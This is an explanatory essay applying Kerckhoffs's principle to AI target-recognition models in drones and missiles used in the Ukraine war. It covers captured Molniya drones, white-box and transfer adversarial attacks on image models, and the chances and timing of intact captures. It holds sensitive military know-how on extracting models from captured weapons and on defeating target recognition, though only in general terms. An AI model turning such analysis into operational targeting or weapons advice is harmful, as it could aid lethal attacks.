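# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Security Through Obscurity in Fielded Military Machine Learning

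## What does Kerckhoffs's principle demand, and what counts as obscurity?

Kerckhoffs's principle, a design rule from military cryptography, requires that a system remain secure even if the enemy has everything about it except the key. The key is a small secret that its owners can replace quickly and easily without redesigning the system, such as the number that a cipher combines with a message to scramble it. Security through obscurity is protection that depends on the enemy not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers accepted Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers long ago. Armed forces now also field drones and missiles that find their targets with machine-learning models, programs that learn to recognise objects from example images, and some of these weapons land intact on the enemy's side. This raises the question of whether a rule written for ciphers can govern them.

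### The codebook problem

In January 1883 a French military journal printed the first half of *La cryptographie militaire*, a study of army ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German at the École des Hautes Études Commerciales in Paris. Armies by then sent orders by telegraph, which an enemy could intercept, and the French army protected its telegrams with a codebook that listed a number for each word or phrase. Every user needed a copy, and a stolen copy did lasting damage. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Sending orders without a cipher was no safer. In 1814, by one general's account, Napoleon's messages recalling his garrisons went out in plain French, and the enemy seized most of the messages.

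Kerckhoffs mainly argued that an army could have a secret method or a widely used one, but hardly both. General Lewal, a former head of the French staff college, wanted every column and post commander to have a cipher. In practice the army confined enciphered correspondence almost entirely to commanders-in-chief, and Kerckhoffs blamed the need for secrecy. He wrote that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, the enemy may compromise it in any engagement where one of them is present, even if there are no traitors among the clerks. The secret he meant was the material part of the system, the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices that people need to apply it, rather than the key. The distinction applies fairly directly to a drone, since the material part is what lands in the enemy's field.

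Kerckhoffs set six requirements for an army cipher:

1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
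6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs remarked that everyone accepted the last three of his requirements, but that people disputed the first three. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, security practitioners Gantmann and Akhawe observe that computers have since made the last three largely irrelevant, while the first three have lasted.

The second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. His treatment of the grille shows how strictly he applied it. A grille is a metal plate with holes cut in it. The sender writes letters through the holes, turns the plate and writes more, which scatters the message over a square of paper. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had improved the device until it seemed unbreakable, and Kerckhoffs praised it as the fruit of long and patient research. He still judged it unfit for war because it had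 to be kept secret. The plate was also the key, so a soldier who lost it would lose both the device and the key.

The third requirement gets less attention, and Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget its clause on replacing the key. The clause matters because, if the owners couldn't choose a new key, a cipher that survived the capture of its machinery would still become useless the first time somebody lost the key. Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalises the second and third requirements to any security system, reasoning that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs considered it essential that users could change the key, but he thought this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the mishaps of a long campaign.

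### "The enemy knows the system"

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle its short form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, reworked material from a confidential report of 1946, so the best-known argument against relying on secret designs began as a secret document. He described a cipher as a family of transformations. A key *i* selects one of them, and the sender applies it to the message *M* to get the cryptogram *E*:

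E = T<sub>i</sub> M

Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation in the family and how likely each key is to be chosen. Only the choice of key, *i*, remains hidden. A system with just one key therefore has no secrecy, since the enemy can reverse its only transformation.

He anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. Part of his answer was that this uncertainty can count as part of the key. If the enemy thinks three types of cipher are equally likely, the uncertainty adds about 1.6 bits to the key (the base-2 logarithm of 3), where each bit doubles the number of possibilities to search. A modern cipher has a key of 128 bits or more, so by this measure a hidden design adds some security, but usually very little. He also answered that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic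 and therefore safe, and is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He allowed that an entirely new system might leave the enemy with no idea what to look for, but thought the designer must still expect the enemy to learn it.

Neither man requires designers to publish their designs. In Petitcolas's definition, everything except the keys "should be considered public knowledge", so designers must work as though the enemy already had the drawings. Whether to release them is a separate decision. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin made the same point in a comment reproduced on an online reference page, also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. A former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre had told him that people there assumed the Kremlin received the unit with serial number 1 of any new device.

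### Three claims under one name

Computer security turned the principle into the slogan "no security through obscurity". In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from a research centre at Purdue University, the writer accepts some of the blame for spreading it, through talks in 1990 and a 1991 textbook on Unix. Soldiers have the slogan "loose lips sink ships", and CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, examines how two competent professions came to disagree. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "obscurity" to mean secrecy as the only defence, secrecy as an added layer, or secrecy as a delay. An argument against one of these may not apply to the others.

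If nothing protects a system once the enemy understands it, secrecy is its only defence. The CERIAS post borrows the word "brittle" for such designs, because discovery leaves little or no protection and the owner cannot repair what has broken. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) adds that relying on secrecy gives owners a false sense of security. Kerckhoffs gave an example of this. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher bureau was away and nobody present had the key. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try breaking it, and within hours the son had the text.

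Secrecy is an added layer when the design would be secure without it. Hall and colleagues, who otherwise argue for openness, concede that hiding a design that already has the best available protection may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. Bellovin gave the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers struggled partly because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the machine's rotors. Bellovin thought that hiding such details makes the enemy's work harder, provided that nobody relies on the secrecy.

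The claim about delay is more modest. Its defenders accept that the enemy will learn the secret and ask only that this happen late enough. The cover time is how long a secret must hold for protecting it to have been worthwhile. Officers in Kerckhoffs's day already argued that wartime orders lose their value within three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and changing the key protects later orders.

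The second requirement rules out only secrecy of the design as the sole defence. A system that survives capture meets it even if its makers also hide the design to gain extra time. Kerckhoffs's own advice went further than his requirement. He told the army to renounce secret methods and adopt only a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He also thought the argument that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours was plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for longer than a day, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can read every other message in the same key.

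He was discussing weak ciphers there, not secret designs, and his two reasons do not apply equally well to weapons. His point about long-lived messages matters little for a drone, whose choice of target is important only for seconds. His point about shared keys matters a good deal, because thousands of drones loaded with the same software are like messages encrypted with the same key, and what the enemy learns from one applies to the rest.

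### What an AI-guided weapon carries

A drone with AI guidance carries a camera, a small computer and a stored model. The computer runs the model on each camera image, and the model outputs boxes around the objects in view, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. Guidance software steers towards one of the boxes, so that the drone can complete its attack after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. The crew also loads mission data for a particular flight or theatre, such as terrain images for navigating without satellite signals, the classes of object to attack, and coordinates. The drone must store all of this on board, because under jamming it cannot fetch anything from a server. After an intact capture, in which the computer and storage are still readable or repairable, the enemy therefore has physical possession of the model as well.

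A model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the layout of its computations, and the weights are the numbers it learns in training; together they determine its output. A toy model for telling trucks from cars might compute a score from an object's length and height in metres:

score = 0.5 × length + 1 × height − 5

A positive score means "truck". A truck 8 metres long and 3 metres high scores 2, and a car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high scores −1.25. The form of the equation is the architecture, and 0.5, 1 and −5 are the weights. Real image-recognition models process pixels through many successive layers, with millions of weights. Developers often use a published architecture, so the weights are usually the part an enemy could not look up.

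An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model makes an error. For example, a model may label a digital photograph of a truck as a bird after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Covering a real truck with painted panels may cause the same error when the model processes a camera image of it.

Attackers can look for such inputs with or without the target model. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its weights. With the toy model, they can see from the weights that a metre of height counts twice as much as a metre of length, so they would start by making the lorry look lower. A real model requires a larger search, but a computer can run it, and the attackers can test each candidate on their own copy before anyone paints a vehicle.

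Attackers who have never seen the target model can still try a transfer attack. They train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on their own photographs of trucks, find a pattern that fools it, and put that pattern on their vehicles in the hope that it will also fool the enemy's model, which it sometimes does. The difference in effectiveness between an attack built on a surrogate and one built on the target model itself shows how much protection secret weights provide.

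### Where models differ from ciphers

Good ciphers meet the second requirement. The US government published the complete specification of its Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. If an enemy captures a radio that uses it and the operators then change the key, the enemy still faces at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. Kerckhoffs believed that a system open to the enemy could be indecipherable in practice but never mathematically. Shannon later proved that even perfect secrecy is possible, though it requires as many possible keys as possible messages. In both accounts, the protection comes from what the enemy still does not know after capturing the system.

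An image-recognition model has no separate key, and whether its weights could serve as one depends on how quickly an army can replace them. Anyone who has the weights can compute the same output as the weapon for any image, and can keep searching until an image fools the model. Researchers have trained models to resist such images, and can sometimes prove that the resistance holds for very small changes to the pixels. But a vehicle's owner can paint, cover or rebuild its whole surface. No known image-recognition model stays reliable against an opponent who has its weights and that much freedom, so none meets the second requirement.

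## What have investigators read from captured AI-guided weapons?

An image-recognition model becomes easy to fool once an enemy has its weights, so it matters how often an enemy captures a weapon in readable condition and what they extract from it. Most of the public evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. The fullest account concerns Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, in the summer of 2026.

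### The Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a small plywood aeroplane that explodes on its target, and it is one of the cheapest weapons in Russia's arsenal. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), it has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, and Russia launches up to ten a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction alone. The standard version needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukrainian crews can detect and jam. Russia had already used AI to reduce this weakness. In May 2026 its defence ministry said that the Molniya-2 could track and pursue targets with machine vision, according to www1.ru's *The internal components of the "Molniya-2" drones* (2026). In www1.ru's *"Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026), an operator with the call sign Artist claimed that the drone could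 finish an attack by itself from up to 500 metres away after losing its link.

The next version had no radio link. At the start of July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, carrying only a camera and a computer, had attacked an important facility. RBC-Ukraine's *"Це поганий знак"* ("This is a bad sign") quotes his warning that navigation, target search and attack were all heading towards full autonomy. He had earlier seen the same arrangement on the V2U, another Russian drone, and he asked Ukrainians to report any similar finds. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports his statement on 3 July that Russia had begun using the new Molniya in large numbers. The Russian news site Lenta.ru covered the story the same day. Its article, *Новую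 «Молнию» ВС России показали на фото* (2026), treats the missing antenna as a sign of autonomy, but it adds little independent confirmation because it relies on Beskrestnov himself and on a Telegram channel's reading of a photograph from a Ukrainian drone.

A missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone by radio. Older drones that fly to preset coordinates don't need a pilot either. To learn whether the Molniya chose its own targets, investigators had to examine its computer.

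On 6 July one of these drones killed three people. According to the New York Times investigation published on 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer that these were the first documented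 civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials date the Russian trials to May and that they had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, before the fatal strike. Some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and officials showed two of them to reporters. Nets can also catch a drone without badly damaging it. The Ukrainian site Censor.NET, in *Anti-drone "traps" in action*, published a photograph of a Molniya tangled in netting over a road in Zaporizhzhia region, but it reports nothing about that drone's electronics.

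The Russian builders evidently expected captures. When Ukrainian crews first shot down an AI Molniya, shortly after the fatal strike, Beskrestnov noted a separate detonation circuit that fires when someone opens the top cover. He said it was meant to destroy the drone before anyone could examine it. The circuit is a simple form of anti-tamper, meaning measures that delay or prevent the extraction of secrets from captured equipment. It is unclear whether the two drones that officials showed to reporters had the same circuit. Investigators got inside at least some of the drones, and the builders had put no further protection on the computer itself.

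### Files on an unencrypted module

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module from the American chip maker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition models on a small robot or drone. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course. They said they could also examine code showing which types of target the drone could recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

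Both of these are mission data. The terrain images show the ground the drone was meant to fly over, and so perhaps its route. Defenders can learn from the list of target types which objects need protection. Investigators could probably have read that list without analysing the model, because a typical object-recognition model outputs a number for each class, and ordinary program code translates the numbers into names such as "propane tank" or "truck". Defenders would need the model's weights, not just these data, to predict which disguise will fool it.

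No published account of the case mentions anyone extracting the weights or testing the recovered model, or claims that investigators recovered its training images. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which implies training on simulated scenes, but Kramer does not explain how Kushnikov knew.

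Investigators can probably copy the weights. On an unencrypted module, the weights normally sit in a file that the program loads at start-up. Someone who can read the terrain images and the code can usually copy that file too, and could then run it on another module of the same type for a few hundred dollars. Ukraine also has reason to keep any such work quiet. When Beskrestnov warned of the new Molniya on 3 July, he said that the Ukrainian military would look for countermeasures quietly. The lack of public reports about the weights is therefore weak evidence that nobody has them.

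The software findings rest only on the word of Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia confirmed from the Times's photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, which settles the hardware of the two intact drones. As Meduza points out, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Kramer reports that the module from the fatal attack lacked encryption, while Tom's Hardware says this of the intact test drones as well. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), a summary in The Insider and Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) all came out after the Times investigation and give much the same account, so they are better counted as copies of one report than as separate confirmations.

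### A different computer in the early reports

In early July some reports named another board. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, wrote that Ukrainians had recovered an autonomous Molniya with a FlyCore FC-202 flight computer, and credited the Ukrainian outlet Ukrainska Pravda. Levytska's 3 July article for Ukrainska Pravda names no board. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* still treated the Nvidia module as speculation and noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip. Nvidia's identification came only with the Times investigation in August.

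The two names may refer to two parts of the same drone. An autonomous aircraft commonly carries a flight controller to move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft stable, and a more powerful computer to process the camera images. *Amovlab Flycore*, a page in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a similarly named board as a flight controller with 1 megabyte of working memory. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for object-recognition models, takes up about 1.2 megabytes, so such a board could hardly search a camera feed for propane tanks. The Klin, another Russian drone, also has both parts, an Australian flight controller and an older Nvidia module, the Jetson TX2, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI-enabled "Klin" drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*.

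No published source identifies the FC-202 as the board in the PX4 documentation, however. Russia may also have tried different computers in different batches, or the first identification may have been a mistake. The difference matters to anyone trying to recover the model, because if the drone carried both boards, the weights would be on the Jetson, and capturing only the flight controller would reveal much less.

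### Plastic sheets around the propane tanks

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting, propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition, as well as roughly 240 miles (about 390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting. The sheeting is a measure against the model itself. It hides part of a tank and changes its outline, and if that makes the model miss the tank, the covered tank is an adversarial example.

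Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read the target list and that the city covered its tanks, but it does not connect the two. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its trial drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. The defenders didn't need the code to think of covering the tanks, because they could have worked out the targets from where the drones fell.

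The published accounts do not mention any test of whether the sheeting works. With a working copy of the model, investigators could compare its output on photographs of bare and covered tanks to learn which arrangement hid them best. Without the weights, they could have tried a surrogate model. If they did neither, the use of sheeting was based on a guess about how the drone recognises a tank. A later drone whose model was trained on images of covered tanks might recognise them despite the sheeting.

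### The same module in other weapons

Ukrainian investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in the V2U drone, an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. The public findings in these cases concern parts, which can be identified by reading the markings on a chip or checking a catalogue. Identifying the parts establishes what a weapon could do, but only analysing the software, by reading its files or running it, can show what the weapon was set up to do.

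Ukraine's military intelligence agency took a V2U apart in June 2025 and found the module on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the drone had a single satellite-navigation module, and the agency thought the V2U probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also infers the drone's abilities from its hardware and behaviour. The V2U lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, has enough computing power to run AI software, and has chosen targets independently on the battlefield and flown in coordinated groups that seem to rely on visual markings. This is fairly strong evidence of autonomy, but it doesn't show which objects the model can recognise or how well.

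The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes a Ukrainian intelligence analysis of a new version with the board number MS001. The strongest claims about it come from a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, who called it a "digital predator" that finds targets without coordinates, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The Jetson Orin module makes this possible, but its presence does not prove that the drone can find targets this way.

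The evidence on the S-71M Monochrome, a Russian air-launched cruise missile, is similar. Ukrainian intelligence published its find on 12 August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* matches the markings to a Jetson Orin NX packaged in March 2025 and suggests that the module could recognise images from the missile's camera and help guide it in the last part of its flight. The suggested role is an informed guess from the specifications, and the article reports no examination of the software.

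Ukraine has reasons to publish the parts it recovers and withhold the software. Chip markings support its complaint that Western components still reach Russia, and The Insider notes that the S-71M's module was manufactured after sweeping export restrictions. Publishing the markings gives away very little, since Russia knows what it installed, but revealing what a recovered model fails to recognise would show Russia exactly what to retrain. Investigators have therefore probably read more than the public record shows.

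Four weapons with the same module do not necessarily run the same model. A Shahed that attacks from long range may look for different objects than a Molniya does over a petrol station. The models on the V2U and the Molniya are more likely to have something in common, because Beskrestnov believes that Russia used the V2U to train its neural network. If he is right, files from one drone could help Ukraine against the other, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

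### Captures with no known reading

An enemy can recover a weapon without being able to read its software. In September 2026, news reports said that Iran had recovered a Dive-LD, an American uncrewed underwater vehicle. The US Navy said that it carried nothing classified, and one analyst doubted that Iran could get into its software. The Navy had an interest in playing down the loss, and even unclassified model weights can help an enemy search for inputs that fool the model. The analyst's doubt is more relevant to whether the software's protection would hold, but it was a judgement about Iran's abilities, not the result of an examination.

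If the protection held, outsiders might never find out, because investigators who cannot open a module have little to show reporters, and the weapon's owner rarely learns that they failed. Cases with readable files are much more likely to reach the news. The Molniya find therefore shows that an army sent out weapons with readable files, but not how common this is.

Nearly all the detailed findings also come from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Russian engineers could have examined any drone that failed to explode there, as Ukraine examined the Molniya.

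## How long does a secret last once thousands of units are in use?

Ukrainian investigators were reading files from an AI-guided Molniya within four months of its first trial flights. Whether that is typical depends on three intervals that add up to the life of the secret. The capture time runs from first use to the first intact capture. The reading time runs from capture until the enemy understands what they have found, and the countermeasure time runs from then until they have a countermeasure that works in the field. Launching more weapons shortens only the capture time, since each launch gives the enemy another chance to recover a readable one. The other two intervals depend mostly on the enemy's engineers and factories.

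### The chance of at least one intact capture

Let p be the probability that a single launch ends in an intact capture. The weapon then avoids intact capture with probability 1 − p. If the launches are independent, all N weapons avoid it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that the enemy gets at least one is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose that one weapon in 200 is captured in readable condition, so that p is 0.5%. After 100 launches, the chance of at least one such capture is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. It passes 50% at the 139th launch and is over 99% after 1,000. One capture is usually enough to expose the model, because units of the same version normally carry the same weights.

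The 0.5% is only an illustration. Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes a count of the weapons it recovers intact, so a realistic value has to rest on rougher evidence. In April 2026 Lenta.ru relayed an estimate from the Russian Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika, which had seen footage of a Geran that fell from a great height without cracking its fibreglass hull. The channel reasoned that, with so many launches, dozens of fairly whole Gerans must have piled up in Ukraine. Avaz's *Ukrajinci objavili snimak*, a Bosnian report that draws on the site Defence Blog, says Russia launched 50,000 to 55,000 of these drones in 2025. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, and one year's launches are the right comparison, p is between about 0.04% and 0.2%.

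That figure is a partisan guess divided by an estimate, and it could be too high or too low. An intact hull does not guarantee a readable computer, and the channel did not say how long the drones had taken to accumulate. On the other hand, Ukraine has no reason to publicize everything it finds.

Interception figures give a rough check on the illustrative value of p. In *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, Fratsyvir (2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement on 26 September that Russia had launched more than 2,730 jet-powered Shaheds that month and that Ukraine was intercepting about 55% of them. That makes roughly 1,500 interceptions. If one in a hundred of the intercepted drones came down readable, p would be about 0.55%, close to the illustrative value. One in a hundred is an assumption, but it doesn't seem high, and the estimate leaves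 out drones that crash on their own.

With 2,730 launches, the chance of at least one intact capture in that month is about 66% if p is 0.04%, and over 99% if p is 0.2%. The capture time for a weapon used on this scale is therefore probably a matter of weeks.

New versions of the Geran fit this pattern. The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down its first two Geran-5s in January 2026, soon after the type appeared, and that one was in good enough condition for specialists to identify some components. In early autumn Russia introduced a smaller version, the K5-K. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* reports that one landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field and that military intelligence took it apart.

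A drone found in one piece isn't always examined. Censor.NET's *In Poltava region, bomb disposal experts discovered and destroyed unexploded drones* describes Shahed and Gerbera drones that fell in populated areas without exploding. Specialists defused them and took them away for controlled detonation, and the article does not mention whether anyone removed the electronics first. Destroying drones before they are examined lowers p. Partial finds raise it, since two damaged drones of the same version may together supply a working computer and readable storage.

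Launches are not independent either, because a faulty batch can bring down many drones at once. For a given average rate, this makes the first capture a little less certain, but the enemy then gets several specimens together. The spares help its engineers because some methods of examination destroy the part.

### How many weapons carry a model

Published production figures cover whole families of drones and rarely separate the units that carry a recognition model. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports an estimate from unnamed sources in Ukraine's forces that Russia builds about 2,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month and holds some 10,000 older, propeller-driven ones. The monthly figure is lower than Zelensky's count of jet-powered launches in September, so either Russia was using up stock or one of the estimates is wrong.

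Only some of these drones recognise targets. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that Russia was already using AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He added that target recognition still makes many errors and that Russia wants to put AI into more of these weapons in 2027. He did not say what share of them have it, which matters because N counts only weapons with the same model. If one jet-powered Geran in ten carried the model, Russia would launch about 270 of those a month, and with p between 0.04% and 0.2% the average wait for an intact capture would be roughly two to nine months. Limiting a model to some of the drones can therefore keep it out of enemy hands for a useful time, which probably isn't possible if every drone carries it.

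Ukraine has the same problem. Brovko's *Ukraine will receive tens of thousands of AI-based systems for attack drones* reported that the American-German company Auterion said in 2025 it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI strike kits by the end of that year, but the article does not confirm delivery. Each kit contains a small computer, a camera and a radio, and can track a moving target from up to a kilometre away. If Ukraine launched all 33,000, it would have at least even odds of losing none of them intact only if p were below about one in 48,000, far lower than any of the rates above.

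Smaller producers add to the total. Dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 quadcopter, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot picks the target, and the onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. Its network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The company did not give NPR a production figure. Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a video feed, in 2026. Most presumably have no AI guidance. If only one in a thousand did, that would be 7,300 weapons, enough to make an intact capture almost certain even if p were as low as 0.1%.

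### Reading what has landed

Understanding a captured weapon can be slow. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes an unnamed institution under Ukraine's defence ministry where researchers dismantle recovered weapons. They document a drone's basic features, map its internal systems, trace the components to their makers and reconstruct what each part does. Reconstructing a piece of Russian technology can take them months or even years. They are short of specialised equipment and expertise, and some components are nearly impossible to decipher without information that manufacturers are often unwilling to share.

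Russian builders make chips harder to identify by scratching off their markings. The researchers think the purpose is to hide the supply chains that bring Western electronics into Russia despite sanctions. Without the markings, identifying a chip takes special equipment and scarce time. One researcher stressed that identification is still possible, and the examination of the K5-K supports this. Military intelligence identified 93 foreign components in it, and UA.News names Texas Instruments and Murata among the makers whose markings Russia had tried to conceal.

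Scratching the marks off chips is a form of security through obscurity that probably takes the builder very little effort per chip. It can only delay the enemy, whose engineers lose hours they could have spent on the next drone.

Extracting a model may take much less time than reverse-engineering an unfamiliar circuit. Engineers have to work out an undocumented chip's function from the outside, but they can copy an unencrypted weights file, which is unlikely to take months.

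Researchers can understand a captured part without knowing whether it matters. In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3 that had run out of fuel and landed in sand without detonating. It had a jet engine, a camera and a mesh modem, which relays video and control signals through other drones. Ukraine therefore had all three technologies about half a year before Russia mass-produced them, but the researchers could not tell from a single aircraft whether or when Russia would do so. They look for hints, such as whether the builders improvised a part's fitting or designed the drone around the part, and they suspect that the letters "E" or "EE" on a tail fin stand for "experiment".

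Capture time starts with the first trial flight over enemy ground, which may be months before there are enough of the weapons to have much effect. A secret may therefore be lost before it brings much benefit. The V2U entered combat in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Ukrainian intelligence had taken one apart by June, about four months later. Russia was still testing drones that chose their own targets at that point.

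### Two clocks that may not start together

The institution's researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce another modification after two or three. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* quotes a similar view from Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones. She said in September 2026 that front-line technology can now change within several months, so Ukraine should try to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead.

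Under the researchers' estimates, whether Ukraine can catch up depends on when Russian engineers start work on the next version. If both sides start on the same day, the next Russian version arrives one to four months before Ukraine has an answer to the old one, so the defenders are always behind. But one researcher said that Russia brings in other technology when it sees the current one becoming less effective. If Russian engineers wait for that signal, the weapon goes unanswered for four to six months and then faces a working countermeasure for two or three months until its replacement arrives. It would be exposed for between a quarter and somewhat under half of its service life.

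The researchers also said that Russia doesn't wait for Ukraine to find a countermeasure and can introduce another modification while Ukraine is still trying to counter the last one. Russia probably plans some changes in advance and makes others in response to sudden failures at the front.

These estimates come from one group of engineers and mostly concern navigation, radio links and engines, so they may not carry over to models. A new modem does not replace the weights, so a drone that changes every two or three months may keep the same model for much longer. Countermeasures can also lag far behind understanding. Ukraine had an intact Geran-3 in 2025 and understood its jet engine, but still had to build faster interceptors. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* gives an interception rate of nearly 60% for Geran-4s over three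 months in 2026, compared with about 95% earlier for conventional Shaheds. Countering a recognition model might need only paint or sheeting, which is quicker to produce, but an army would still have to put it on every object worth hiding.

### What a month of delay is worth

The value of secrecy depends on how often the owner replaces the secret. Suppose the enemy needs C months after a model's first use to build a working countermeasure, secrecy adds d months to that, and the owner replaces the model every R months. Each version is then exposed for R − C − d months, or not at all if that number is negative.

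This example assumes that the enemy needs five months to develop a countermeasure and that secrecy adds one more. The last column below shows the total that the extra month saves over five years, if every new version forces the enemy to start again.

| Model replaced every | Exposed months per version, no secrecy | Exposed months per version, with secrecy | Exposed months saved over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
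| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 months | 55 | 54 | 1 |

Suppose an enemy needs five months to counter a new model, or six if the model is kept secret. An army that replaces its model every three months gains nothing from the extra month, because each version retires before the enemy can counter it. If a model stays in service for 60 months, secrecy reduces its exposure from 55 months to 54, which would hardly justify much expense. Secrecy helps most when the army replaces its model every six months, because it then protects each version until the replacement arrives and prevents a month of exposure each time. A model's cover time, the period its protection must last, is therefore the time until the next version reaches the units. If protection ends sooner, the model is exposed for the rest of its service.

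The result at six months depends on how fast the enemy works. If the enemy needs only four months, each version is exposed for two months without secrecy and one month with it. If the enemy needs six, secrecy adds nothing. If every value between four and six months is equally likely, the extra month from secrecy reduces exposure by an average of three quarters of a month per version. The owner rarely knows the enemy's speed, so secrecy is partly insurance against a wrong guess.

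The table's figures also depend on a new version of the model making the old countermeasure useless. If a disguise still works after retraining, replacing the model faster achieves much less than the table shows.

A replacement model also has to reach the weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) describes a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in mid-August 2026. Of its nearly 100 foreign parts, 12 had readable date markings, and some timing chips dated from March. Even the newest of those 12 parts took about five months to get from the factory to the battlefield. Because a model is a file, crews can in principle load a new one shortly before launch. But an army that installs the model at the factory and then stores the drones will be launching old versions for months, whatever its replacement schedule.

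### Six secrets with known dates

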